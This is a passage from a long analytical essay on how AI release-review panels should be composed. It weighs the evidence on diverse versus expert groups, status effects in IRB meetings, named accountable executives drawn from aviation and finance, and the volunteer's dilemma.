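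However, the random group's members were nearly as skilled as the best solvers. In a typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. An engineer and a lawyer probably differ far more in their ability to judge a cybersecurity test.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main assumptions:

- Every solver either improves on its starting point or leaves it unchanged.
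- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- For any answer short of the best, at least one solver in the population can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, there is some group size at which randomly drawn solvers will outperform the same number of top performers from a larger random draw. The proof relies on very large numbers of solvers. A large enough random group never gets stuck because it includes every kind of solver. The top performers in a large enough draw are all copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck.

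In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the result trivial because the same solver can be picked repeatedly. She gives an example with six solvers. Fifty random picks, with repeats, will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty from 10,000 random picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver. The full team is therefore compared with just one of its members, and it unsurprisingly wins. An employer, by contrast, cannot hire copies of the same applicant. Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem, which can fail if two answers have the same value. When she reran the simulation, groups with the highest possible diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

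Defenders have answered some of these points. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) write in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the mistake about equal values is easy to fix, and that later work identified diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. Singer has proposed a different measure of diversity, based on how much of the range of available methods a group's members cover together. Grim and colleagues also repeated the original simulation 1,000 times, and the random group won 97.6% of the runs.

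The objection that the Hong-Page theorem is trivial is harder to answer. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) lists ten assumptions behind the theorem, including an unlimited supply of clones of each problem solver and complete agreement about how good each answer is. Together they imply that the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously, which no real panel does. Romaniega still considers diversity important, but thinks the theorem is poor evidence for its importance.

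Research on when diverse groups outperform experts is more useful for choosing a panel. In the original simulation, a solver that did best on one problem had no advantage on the next, so Grim and colleagues describe the top performers as lucky rather than expert. When they gave nearby points similar values, skill carried over between problems and groups of experts usually did better. A security engineer who has tested a dozen models probably has skills that carry over to the next one, at least for familiar kinds of attack, but past success is a weaker guide to hazards nobody has seen before.

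The simulation also involved searching among thousands of answers, whereas a panel often has to answer yes or no. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf (2026) notes that Hong and Page's approach does not apply to choices between two options and offers a model that does. Each member of a nine-person team consults five sources of evidence, some more reliable than others, and the team decides by majority. The experts mostly relied on the same sources, so they rarely disagreed, and their team beat its best member by at most 1.7 percentage points.

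Diverse teams outperformed the experts when their members' average accuracy was less than about 8 percentage points below the experts'. The experts did better when the gap was larger, which happened when many sources were unreliable. Having members share their evidence as well as their opinions changed which group did better in only one of the ten scenarios, although Duijf had expected it to help diverse teams a lot.

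The 8-point figure comes from a simulation and is not a rule for real panels. Still, the pattern suggests that non-technical members add most where engineers have little advantage, such as predicting how patients will act on a chatbot's medical advice. They probably add least when judging whether a test of hacking ability was sound. An earlier simulation study, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012), similarly notes that ability tends to matter more than diversity when problems are technical and difficult.

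### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Mixed panels may be justified even if they are no more accurate. If engineers knew exactly how likely a system was to cause harm, someone would still have to decide whether the benefits were worth the risk, and training in machine learning gives nobody special authority on that question. Schuett and colleagues list that judgment among the main difficulties of assessing AI risks, and add that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most.

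Two members can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to release a system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the harm from clearing a dangerous system and *F* the harm from blocking a safe one. Blocking does less expected harm than clearing when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*). A member who thinks a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore block any system with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. One who thinks it is 99 times as bad should block at anything over 1%. If both put the chance at 5%, the first will vote to clear the system and the second will vote to block it.

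Total harm also doesn't show who is harmed. A therapy chatbot might help a million mildly anxious people and make a few hundred suicidal people worse. The company earns money from the million, and the few hundred may have no say unless someone on the panel speaks for them.

This argument supports some kinds of variety better than others. A lawyer can explain what the law requires and an ethicist can expose a weak argument, but neither has more right than an engineer to decide what risks other people should bear. People the system will affect have a stronger claim to a seat. But one patient, for example, cannot represent all patients, and a company that picks the patient can choose someone agreeable. Some critics would therefore prefer elected governments to set the limits.

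A company can settle value questions in advance and leave the panel to apply the answers, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly does by defining how severe a harm must be to fall within its scope. But value judgements also enter into findings that look technical. When OpenAI treats a model as having reached a danger level because it cannot rule out that it has, it is judging that a missed hazard would be worse than a false alarm. An engineer on the panel has to make similar choices whenever the evidence is incomplete.

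The formal models offer little help with such disagreements. Hong and Page assume everyone ranks the possible answers the same way. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* criticises a related family of models for assuming that scientists with the same evidence will agree on how valuable each approach is. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions do.

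The value argument also changes what counts as success. A panel that catches more hazards only by raising more false alarms is no more accurate. But if the people at risk would accept that trade and the engineers would not, including the people at risk still improves the decision from their point of view.

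## The case that technical members decide whatever the membership

Sceptics of mixed panels think non-technical members who notice a hazard seldom persuade their colleagues to act on it, because the people who understand the system steer the discussion and everyone else follows. If so, a company can add a lawyer and a physician to a panel of engineers without changing the panel's decisions.

### How groups decide whom to follow

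Sociologists have a theory of why some members of a group talk more and win more arguments than others. It relies on status characteristics, which are attributes, such as sex, education or occupation, that people value differently and associate with doing a task well or badly. Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, trace the theory to experiments from the 1950s, in which groups of strangers with equal standing soon became unequal. The same members tended to get more chances to speak, speak more, receive more praise for their ideas and have more influence. When members already differed in rank or occupation, the inequality appeared almost at once, even if the difference had nothing to do with the task.

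According to the theory, members first look for clues about who will be good at the task. They give most weight to attributes closely tied to the task, but they also use other differences unless something shows that those are irrelevant, which Berger and colleagues call the "burden of proof" process. Members then ask more questions of the person they expect to do well, rate that person's suggestions more highly and give way when they disagree. As a result, the favoured person seems more competent, which confirms the members' expectations.

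On an AI review panel, engineers would lead the discussion of a hacking test, and probably should. For supporters of mixed panels, the most worrying part of the theory is the burden of proof process. It implies that engineers would also lead the discussion of whether a lonely teenager will believe what a chatbot tells her, because nobody has shown that their training is irrelevant to that question.

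The theory covers groups that share a task and must reach a joint decision, which includes review panels. But much of the evidence comes from students and schoolchildren in short experiments, and the effect of outside status weakened when members knew each other better. A panel that has met every month for years may therefore be more equal than a group of strangers in a laboratory.

### How IRB members establish authority

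Laura Stark recorded IRB meetings and argues in *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) that the boards' decisions came partly from a "warranting process", in which members worked out who had the most persuasive claim to knowledge about the matter. A warrant can draw on professional or personal experience, but it works only if the rest of the group accepts it.

Stark (2007), in *Victims in Our Own Minds?*, describes a researcher who needed a review board to stretch the rules so that she could recruit the right subjects. A psychologist on the board urged his colleagues to allow it, partly because of their discussion and partly because of what he knew about her: "she's very conscientious." The board let her proceed, although its chair acknowledged that it might have to apologise to the government if something went wrong.

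IRB votes are nearly always unanimous, and the strongest dissent Stark saw was an abstention. She told Inside Higher Ed that members tend to arrive disagreeing and leave in real agreement, and that the big question is who counts as an expert and speaks well enough to persuade the others. A unanimous vote may therefore reflect the judgement of one member who persuaded the rest.

Stark also offers a reason why a panel might seat people it doesn't listen to. When the US government set up local ethics committees in 1966, it let them decide what counted as proper treatment of research subjects. The promise that a committee had followed the right procedure mattered more than what it decided, and Stark thinks this is why the rules emphasize which types of people must serve. An AI company could similarly point to the physician on its panel as proof that it takes care, even if the physician had never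 changed a decision.

Still, her account supports a weaker claim than the sceptics make. Board members gave authority to whoever they accepted as an expert on the point, and personal experience could count as expertise. When a panel discusses a therapy chatbot, a nurse who has looked after suicidal patients might have the strongest claim to expertise. But Stark says the boards she studied in depth were among the better-functioning ones she had come across, so other boards may be less willing to accept personal experience as expertise.

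Members may also fail to offer an opinion, especially when the technology is new to them. Sellers, Samuel and Derrick (2019), in *Reasoning "Uncharted Territory"*, interviewed 19 members of British university ethics committees about research that uses social media. Six had never seen such a proposal, and only five explicitly mentioned using social media in their personal lives. One called himself "too old" for it and wondered whether he was the right person to comment. A physician who has never used a chatbot might feel the same, even though the panel needs her knowledge of patients.

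### How an objection gets lost

Suppose a panel is reviewing a chatbot that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in tests. The engineer who presents the results asks whether 99% is high enough, so the panel talks about the score. A physician says that people with eating disorders rarely ask for anything that sounds dangerous. The engineer replies that the physician has misunderstood, because the filter already covers self-harm. The physician doesn't know how the filter works or what the testers typed, so she can't tell whether this answers her point. At the next meeting she comments on the wording of the warning to users.

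Each step has a counterpart in medical panels. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, members said that lead reviewers were important in guiding discussion and that chairs were influential. Members also read the same application differently, and some started with the information sheet "as if they were a participant". A panel may lose the benefit of that starting point if discussion always begins with the technical file.

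Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies from around the world in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*. They report that most members who are neither scientists nor employees of the institution concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists' opinions about the rest. Few studies looked at how membership affects decisions, so this is better evidence about how members see their role than about whether they change the outcome.

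A community member can come to question her colleagues less without anyone silencing her. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* (Clairmont, Doerksen and colleagues, 2025) quotes Slaven, a community representative who served on the ethics board of a Montreal hospital. As she learned the jargon and came to feel part of the group, she asked fewer basic questions. Her colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning, and she thought, "Who am I to question their judgment?" She decided her efforts would be best spent on the consent document. Clairmont and colleagues see this as "testimonial smothering", a philosopher's term for saying less because the audience seems unlikely to take it in.

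Slaven's experience complicates the finding that status matters less as people get to know each other. Familiarity made her more comfortable but less useful as an outsider.

People can also be more persuasive when they speak in the panel's terms. *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals* describes the patient experts who attend meetings of the British body that decides which drugs the health service should fund. Two felt they had not needed to be there. Another made a compelling case because she could describe her illness and recovery in terms that suited the committee. Patients who can do that may not be typical of those who take the drug.

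### What an ignored member is worth

In the earlier example, five engineers together catch about 58% of hazards, and their shared training hides 40% from them. If a physician joins who can see those and notices half of them, the panel catches another 20% of all hazards, or about 78% in total, provided it always hears and follows her.

But suppose she mentions only half of the hazards she notices, and her colleagues follow her on 40% of those. The panel then acts on only a fifth of what she notices (0.5 × 0.4), so her contribution falls from 20 percentage points to 4, and the panel catches about 62%.

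| Panel | Hazards caught |
|---|---|
| Five engineers | 58% |
| Six engineers | 59% |
| Five engineers and a physician who speaks up half the time and whom they follow 40% of the time | 62% |
| The same, but she always speaks up | 66% |
| The same, but she speaks up half the time and they always follow her | 68% |
| Five engineers and a physician whom they always hear and follow | 78% |

The numbers are invented, although researchers have counted who speaks at real IRB meetings and have run experiments on whether groups use facts that only one member knows. The example shows that a physician's seat can be worth filling even if the sceptics are right that she has little influence. Adding a sixth engineer raises the total by less than one point, and the physician adds more than that as long as the panel acts on more than about 5% of what she notices.

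Ignoring her also prevents some false alarms. If following her every time would stop another 5% of safe systems, acting on a random fifth of her objections would stop only another 1%. Her useful warnings and her false alarms both fall by four-fifths, so the panel becomes less cautious but no better at judging which systems are safe. To judge better, it would have to dismiss her mistaken objections more often than her correct ones, which is difficult if her colleagues cannot see the hazards she is describing.

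### When deferring is right

Some philosophers would say that the physician should often defer to the technical members. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert does. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. If physicists have to trust one another's work, we can hardly expect a lawyer on a panel to check a machine learning experiment. A lawyer who tried to assess it alone would probably judge it less well than the technical members.

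Scientists on panels also defer to other members. Hunt, a biomedical researcher who chairs a college IRB, responds to Stark in *Behind Closed Doors, Part 2*. Hunt has little experience of the kind of observational research Stark does, and might rely on colleagues from psychology and political science to explain a study's methods and perhaps settle some "ill-informed concerns". On this view, a board is working as it should when it gives some members' expertise more weight on a particular study.

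The harder problem is knowing which expert to trust. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use: how well each expert argues and answers objections, whether other experts agree, and each expert's credentials, stake in the answer and track record. Goldman noted that a non-expert can sometimes check a track record directly. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens when an expert said it would.

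A non-technical member could therefore ask whether the engineer who vouches for a filter also built it, or whether the company's last three predictions about its filters came true. Agreement among engineers is weaker evidence if they all learned the same methods. These checks help least with new kinds of hazard, where the panel most needs a second opinion, because nobody has a track record of predicting them.

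Sensible deference can also make a vote worse. In the earlier voting example, three engineers and two less accurate non-technical members reached the right verdict about 85% of the time when all five voted on their own views. If both non-technical members copy the same engineer, that engineer controls three of the five votes, and the panel is right only as often as that engineer, 80% of the time. Each of the two has become more accurate, but the other engineers' votes no longer affect the result. The panel would be right about 90% of the time if the two abstained or followed the majority of the engineers.

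Hardwig's argument applies only where the expert knows more. An engineer may know how often a filter fails but have no special knowledge of what a suicidal person does after getting past it. Engineering also can't settle how much risk other people should accept, so a lawyer can trust the engineer's estimate of the odds and still vote to block a release. Tumilty and colleagues cite research in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. If such people sit on a panel and defer on everything, the panel never learns that they would set a different limit on acceptable risk.

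In practice, technical questions can be hard to separate from ethical ones. Clairmont and colleagues point out that researchers long considered it scientifically appropriate to exclude women from clinical trials, a practice now widely seen as both an ethical and a scientific mistake. A board member who deferred to the scientists on scientific questions would have had no reason to object to excluding women.

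### What sceptics would do instead

Some people who accept this criticism would still keep mixed panels, but give non-technical members more training and support. The experiments on status suggest that training only the non-technical members may not be enough. Cohen and Roper (1972), whose study Berger and colleagues recount, taught Black schoolchildren to build a radio and to teach others how to do it. This alone did not make mixed groups of Black and white children more equal when they later played a board game together. The groups became significantly more equal when the Black children also taught the white children, which changed what the white children expected.

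For an AI panel, this implies that the engineers need to see the physician be right about something. She might present past cases in which patients misused medical advice and ask the engineers to predict what the patients did, then tell them. A chair could also say at the start that skill at testing models doesn't imply skill at predicting users. Stulac (1975), whose work Berger and colleagues describe, told groups of children that a new task needed several abilities and that reading skill was unrelated to them. Children with a reputation as good readers then dominated much less.

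One drawback of training is that it may teach outsiders to think like insiders, as Slaven's experience suggests. A panel could limit this by teaching non-technical members enough to follow a discussion and question a test, without expecting them to judge it as an engineer would. It could also let any member order an investigation without first persuading the engineers. In the example, that would raise the share of hazards caught from 62% to as much as 68%, even if the physician still spoke up only half the time.

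A panel can also use non-technical experts as consultants. If it asks a psychiatrist for a written opinion on a therapy chatbot, the psychiatrist has clear authority on the question and nobody can interrupt them. Tumilty and colleagues found that outside experts had helped the IRBs that used them, though little is known about how often boards do so. But a panel is unlikely to hire a consultant to look for a hazard that all its engineers have overlooked, so consulting works better for hazards the panel already suspects.

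The most radical proposal is to leave the technical assessment to a small expert panel and the value questions to a separate body. The Mohawk community of Kahnawá:ke in Quebec does something similar for research connected to its diabetes prevention project. As Clairmont and colleagues describe it, the project's research team first reviews each proposal's scientific quality and ethics and can suggest changes. A community advisory board then makes the final decision and supervises the work from design to assessment. The board's members come from local organisations, community-based research and the general public, and they judge proposals by the community's principles.

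Serving on a separate board may change how members see themselves. Tumilty and colleagues cite a comparison in which non-scientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their communities. The Kahnawá:ke board also makes the final decision, so researchers have to persuade it.

An AI company would find this harder to copy. The Kahnawá:ke board represents one community with shared traditions, whereas a chatbot may have users in a hundred countries who disagree about which risks are worth taking. The body that handles values would also depend on the technical panel's report. If the engineers wrote only that a model was "safe enough", they would already have made the value judgement. They would need to report how likely each harm was, who would suffer it and how uncertain they were, and leave the other body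 to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

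## The case that one named person should answer for the decision

Other critics object to all committees and want one named person to answer for a release. Some of their best evidence comes from military aviation, where an inquiry into a fatal fire found that nobody in a crowded safety system was responsible for the risk.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board. The RAF's own inquiry concluded that a hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, now a judge, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, after two years of work.

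One of its chapters, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how the Ministry of Defence lost track of who was responsible for keeping aircraft safe. In the 1990s, a Chief Engineer was responsible overall for the airworthiness of every RAF fleet. He chaired regular reviews where he cross-questioned senior officers, who had to justify the safety of their aircraft. One former official recalled that "you would get skinned alive" for not knowing the state of your fleet.

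The ministry abolished the post in 2000, and responsibility spread across a growing number of departments and boards. By 2005 the ministry's own safety centre reported that people saw the system as "confusing and seemingly dysfunctional". Haddon-Cave concluded that risk was handled "with everyone involved but no-one responsible".

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) later joked that the ministry had more safety committees than the United Nations. He also warned against the false comfort of consensus and praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". So his complaint was about groups in which nobody objects and nobody answers for the result, and a panel with a member willing to object and a clear decision-maker might have satisfied him.

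The Nimrod case is an imperfect test of individual accountability. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer during years of reorganisation and budget cuts, including a target of cutting its logistics costs by 20%, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing the post. The hazard also predated the reorganisation, since it came from design choices that began in the 1960s. The fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s raised no alarm, so the hazard persisted through the years that Haddon-Cave considered the high point of RAF airworthiness.

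### How regulators name someone

After the review, Britain gave named officers, called duty holders, "personal legal responsibility" for operating military aircraft safely (Atherton, 2014). The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists three levels of duty holder, from the top of each service down to the unit. These officers can delegate authority over airworthiness, but they remain responsible for it. Without such a rule, a chief executive could appoint a release officer and leave that person to take all the blame.

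US airlines must name an "accountable executive". The current rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2015) on eCFR, requires this person to have final authority over operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety. Many charter operators and aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. An AI company that adopted the same test could not choose a safety officer with no budget and no power to stop a launch, and would probably have to name its chief executive.

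British finance has a similar system, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis to make senior managers personally responsible, according to VinciWorks' *What’s changing in SMCR?*. Firms document what each senior manager is responsible for and map how the roles fit together. The regime also has a catch-all role, which Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* describes as overall responsibility for any area not otherwise allocated to an approved manager. AI companies could use such a role for hazards that fall between departments. For example, if a chatbot encourages an eating disorder, the security team may see it as a medical matter and the lawyers may see it as a product matter.

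Regulators are now simplifying the regime, and they and the government want to halve its burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Their continued support for the principle isn't evidence that naming managers has prevented harm.

The aviation figures have a similar limit. In *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the Federal Aviation Administration identified 123 airline accidents over ten years with causes that a safety management system could have mitigated. But such a system also includes hazard analysis, monitoring and staff training, so the count is weak evidence of what the accountable executive contributes. Banks and airlines also answer to an outside regulator, while an AI executive who signs under a company's own policy may answer only to the board.

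### When reviewers rely on one another

Adding reviewers can also change how carefully each one works. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Scott Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. A single event can defeat every layer of protection at once, as when damage to one part of a DC-10 airliner cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People may check less carefully because others have checked already or will check later. They may also take more risks because they feel protected. On an AI panel, every member might rely on the same flawed test report, each might skim the pages that a colleague understands better, and developers might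 submit a riskier model because they expect the panel to stop anything dangerous.

Norman's example of shirking is the review of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the fault.

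The harm from shirking depends heavily on how strong the shirking is. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) compared two versions of Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective. In Sagan's version, each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In the other, each additional guard lowers it by 15% of its current level. The table applies both versions to reviewers who each have some independent chance of catching a hazard.

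| Reviewers | Panel catches, if each extra member costs everyone 15 points | Panel catches, if each extra member costs everyone 15% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two reviewers are best and six are useless, while under Bunn's, a panel of five does well. Bunn thought his assumption was more plausible because experienced operators around the world use large guard forces. He had no data on how much guards actually shirk, and suggested using mock attacks to collect some. A company that tests its reviewers with a planted flaw could likewise try panels of different sizes.

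Bunn also pointed out that being in a group can make people braver. Guards who would run from a fight they expected to lose may stay if they have enough colleagues to win. Similarly, a physician with one ally on a panel might press an objection she would have dropped if she were alone.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system. Adding guards could backfire because of failures they shared. Shirking wasted effort and made those shared failures worse, but overcompensation did not cause backfiring. If review panels behave the same way, the result supports choosing reviewers who fail in different ways at least as much as it supports using fewer reviewers.

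### The volunteer's dilemma

A panel can also fail after everyone has spotted the hazard, because each member leaves it to someone else to speak. Diekmann (1985) modelled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose *N* members all see the same problem. Each member who raises it loses *c*, perhaps an evening's work and a colleague's goodwill, and every member gains *b* if at least one of them raises it. Because *b* is larger than *c*, any member would speak up if nobody else could.

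Let *q* be the probability that each member stays silent. A member who speaks gets *b* − *c*. A silent member gets *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 members speaks, for an average of *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)). In the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone follows the same strategy and nobody gains by changing, these two amounts must be equal. So *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)), and the chance that nobody speaks is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

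If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, each member of a two-person panel speaks 80% of the time, and both stay silent 4% of the time. On a panel of five, each member speaks 33% of the time, and all five stay silent about 13% of the time. On a panel of twelve, each speaks 14% of the time, and all twelve stay silent about 17% of the time. The chance that everyone stays silent keeps rising as the panel grows but never reaches 20%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

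If the panel gives one member the duty to raise problems, and everyone knows it, she can no longer expect anyone else to speak. She gets nothing if she stays silent and *b* − *c* if she speaks, so she speaks, and the chance that nobody speaks falls to zero without any threat of punishment. She is no worse off than before, because members of the original panel also averaged *b* − *c*, and her colleagues now get the full benefit without having to speak.

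This result assumes that everyone sees the problem, that everyone has the same amount to lose by speaking and that nobody starts with an assigned role. On a mixed panel, a physician may know that only she can see a medical hazard, so she can't leave it to someone else to raise. Varied expertise could therefore reduce this kind of silence. Members also face different risks, since an employee may jeopardize a promotion by speaking while an outside professor risks only brief awkwardness. If every member has more to lose than to gain by speaking, nobody speaks, whatever the size of the panel.

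Members of a real panel can also notice that nobody has raised the problem and then raise it themselves, whereas the players in Diekmann's game choose at the same time. The game predicts that larger groups are more likely to stay silent, but experiments do not always find this.

Assigning the duty to one person works only if she notices the problem. If she notices 80% of problems and her colleagues leave everything to her, the panel stays silent about the other 20%, which is worse than the 13% for five members with no assigned roles. A panel could instead give each member the duty to speak about one kind of hazard. It could also make speaking up easier, for example by asking every member for written concerns before the meeting. Halving the burden of speaking up would cut the five-member panel's chance of silence from about 13% to about 6%.

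### Feeling responsible, checking and taking the blame

Sharing a decision can have three effects that people often confuse. A panel member may feel less responsible because eleven others voted too. She may check less, reading the summary but not the test results. Or she may be harder to blame afterwards, because nobody can tell whose advice led to the release.

A person can feel responsible, or be easy to blame, without checking the work or speaking up. A panel member may feel fully responsible and still skip the section that a colleague knows best. An executive who signs a 200-page report without reading it is easy to blame but has checked nothing. In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, members stay silent because they calculate that someone else will speak, and feeling responsible doesn't change that calculation.

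A signature mainly settles who takes the blame if something goes wrong. Supporters expect this to make the signer check more carefully, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. Everyone else could check less, though, because the signer will take the blame.

### What a single decider gets wrong

Defenders of panels reply that a single decision-maker may have the conflict of interest that a panel is meant to check. An executive who controls the budget can pay for a safety fix but also answers for the company's profits. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who make or share the release decisions, are in this position.

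The Nimrod inquiry also supports this reply, because naming a leader for the aircraft's support team did little good when he had too many other duties and not enough oversight. The ministry expected him to deliver savings as well as safety. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, cost targets and reorganisation distracted him and a colleague from the Nimrod's safety case, the document meant to show that the aircraft was safe. He said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of supervision above him.

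Investigators can also blame the wrong person. Haddon-Cave warned that it is easy to fault whoever was holding the screwdriver, and his review also criticised two successive heads of defence logistics who had pursued the cuts. If an AI company names a mid-ranking officer, investigators might stop at that officer and never ask who set the launch date.

A person deciding alone can also miss hazards that others would catch. In the earlier example, one engineer caught 30% of hazards, while five engineers with the same training caught 58%. Even the RAF's Chief Engineer, who answered for airworthiness, brought other senior engineers into his reviews, so he didn't have to find every fault himself.

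### A panel that advises and a person who signs

Many people who want one named person to decide would therefore keep the panel as an adviser. The panel would give its advice in writing, and the named person would sign the decision and have to explain any choice to overrule the panel.

Aviation combines groups with a single responsible person. The FAA describes large airlines in which each division has a safety committee, chaired by the division's most senior manager and usually supported by a staff working group. Most of these airlines also have a company-wide committee, and the flight safety department reports directly to the accountable executive. In the British armed forces, the Military Aviation Authority's (MAA) *RA1020 Issue 13* requires each duty holder to appoint a senior operator and a chief air engineer, among others. The MAA External Audit Panel confirmed that engineers responsible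 for airworthiness can also bypass their commanders and go directly to the MAA.

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative wants a trial sponsor to explain why it overruled its data and safety monitoring board. Similarly, an AI company could send the panel's advice and the executive's reasons for the decision to a board committee. Whoever reviews them should not work for that executive, since an employee may hesitate to call the boss's explanation weak.

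In a review of a therapy chatbot, the physician might write that the tests left out users with eating disorders, and the engineers might write that the filter had passed every test. The executive could still release the chatbot, but would have to answer the physician's point on the record. If users were later harmed, an investigator could see who had noticed the danger and who had accepted it, and the executive could not claim that the panel had made the decision.

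The arrangement doesn't remove Sagan's problem. Panel members may take less care because the executive is answerable, and the executive may do the same because the panel has already checked. Asking each member to sign separate advice would make it harder for members to rely on one another.

It also creates more paperwork, which can hide hazards as well as reveal them. The Nimrod's safety case was a large set of documents that declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, easy-to-understand documents and proposed calling them "risk cases". A panel might similarly limit its advice to one page on the most serious hazard, the evidence for it and what would change the members' minds.

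Finally, if the executive has to explain only disagreements with the panel, following it is easier than overruling it. That helps when the panel has found a real hazard, but it also makes the panel's false alarms less likely to be overruled. And if the panel has missed a hazard, an executive who agrees with it can sign without giving reasons. A company could avoid this by requiring the executive to give reasons for every decision.

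## Do outside and non-technical members change decisions?

Supporters of mixed panels expect outside and non-technical members to change some decisions, while sceptics expect them to change very few. No published study seems to have tested whether they do on a panel that decides whether to release an AI model. The closest evidence comes from recordings of hospital IRB meetings and two bodies that review AI projects, one at a university and one at a police force.

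### Who speaks at IRB meetings

*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) compared community members with the other members of review boards at large medical research centres. A community member has no other tie to the institution and is often also the board's nonscientist. The team taped 17 meetings that community members attended, coded the transcripts, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

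IRBs often ask one member to lead the review of an application and may name a second and a third reviewer. Community members seldom led reviews and were hesitant to do so. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than colleagues in the same roles. When they reviewed an application, they were more likely than other reviewers to raise confidentiality.

Community members played "a markedly greater role" when they had no assigned role. In those cases, they talked more than others about what the consent form tells participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a nonscientist's view of the study and the form more than they represented the community.

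But *The Silent Majority*, a companion analysis by Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), found that chairs and lead reviewers contributed substantially to meetings at eight leading medical centres, while the other members said little. Between 8 and 21 people attended, with a median of 16. A community member could therefore speak more than most of her colleagues and still have only a small part in the discussion.

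The recordings also leave open whether community members changed the board's decisions, since Lidz and colleagues set out only to describe what those members contributed. In a count of who spoke about what, a member who got one sentence of a consent form rewritten could look the same as one who stopped a dangerous trial.

Still, the pattern suggests that giving members part of a review to lead matters more than giving them a seat. If the chair and the lead reviewers do most of the talking, a physician on an AI panel who never leads a review will probably say little. The panel could ask her to lead the review of one part of the file, such as how patients would use the model. The community members' hesitation suggests that she would also need time and help to prepare.

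### What a large board leaves out

In the same research project, Lidz's team recorded 20 meetings at ten medical centres, covering 104 applications, according to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*. For each requirement in the Common Rule, the team checked whether the application dealt with it adequately and, if not, whether the board discussed it.

| Requirement | Applications that left it open | Board discussed it | Board did not discuss it |
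|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise risks | 82 | 65 | 17 (21%) |
| Weigh risks against benefits | 91 | 39 | 52 (57%) |
| Select subjects fairly | About 52 | About 21 | About 31 (60%) |

*Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013) presents these percentages as shares of all reviews, but the counts show they are shares of only the applications that left the point unresolved. The gap is still large, since for half of the 104 applications, the file did not adequately weigh risks against benefits and the board did not discuss the matter either.

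Boards discussed informed consent in 98% of reviews. One IRB member who heard the results complained that boards spend all their time "fussing about the wording of the consent form". Community members without an assigned role also concentrated on consent, which boards almost always discussed anyway. Fair selection of subjects was the topic boards most often left undiscussed, though an outsider might be especially useful there. Lidz found several studies that excluded all vulnerable people, and boards often didn't ask why.

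This seems to count against mixed panels, but the recordings don't include similar boards without community members for comparison. Consent may get so much attention partly because community members are there to ask about it. The sample may also be unusual, since about half of the boards the project approached refused to take part. Lidz was impressed by how thoughtful the discussions were and said they "just sometimes don't cover everything".

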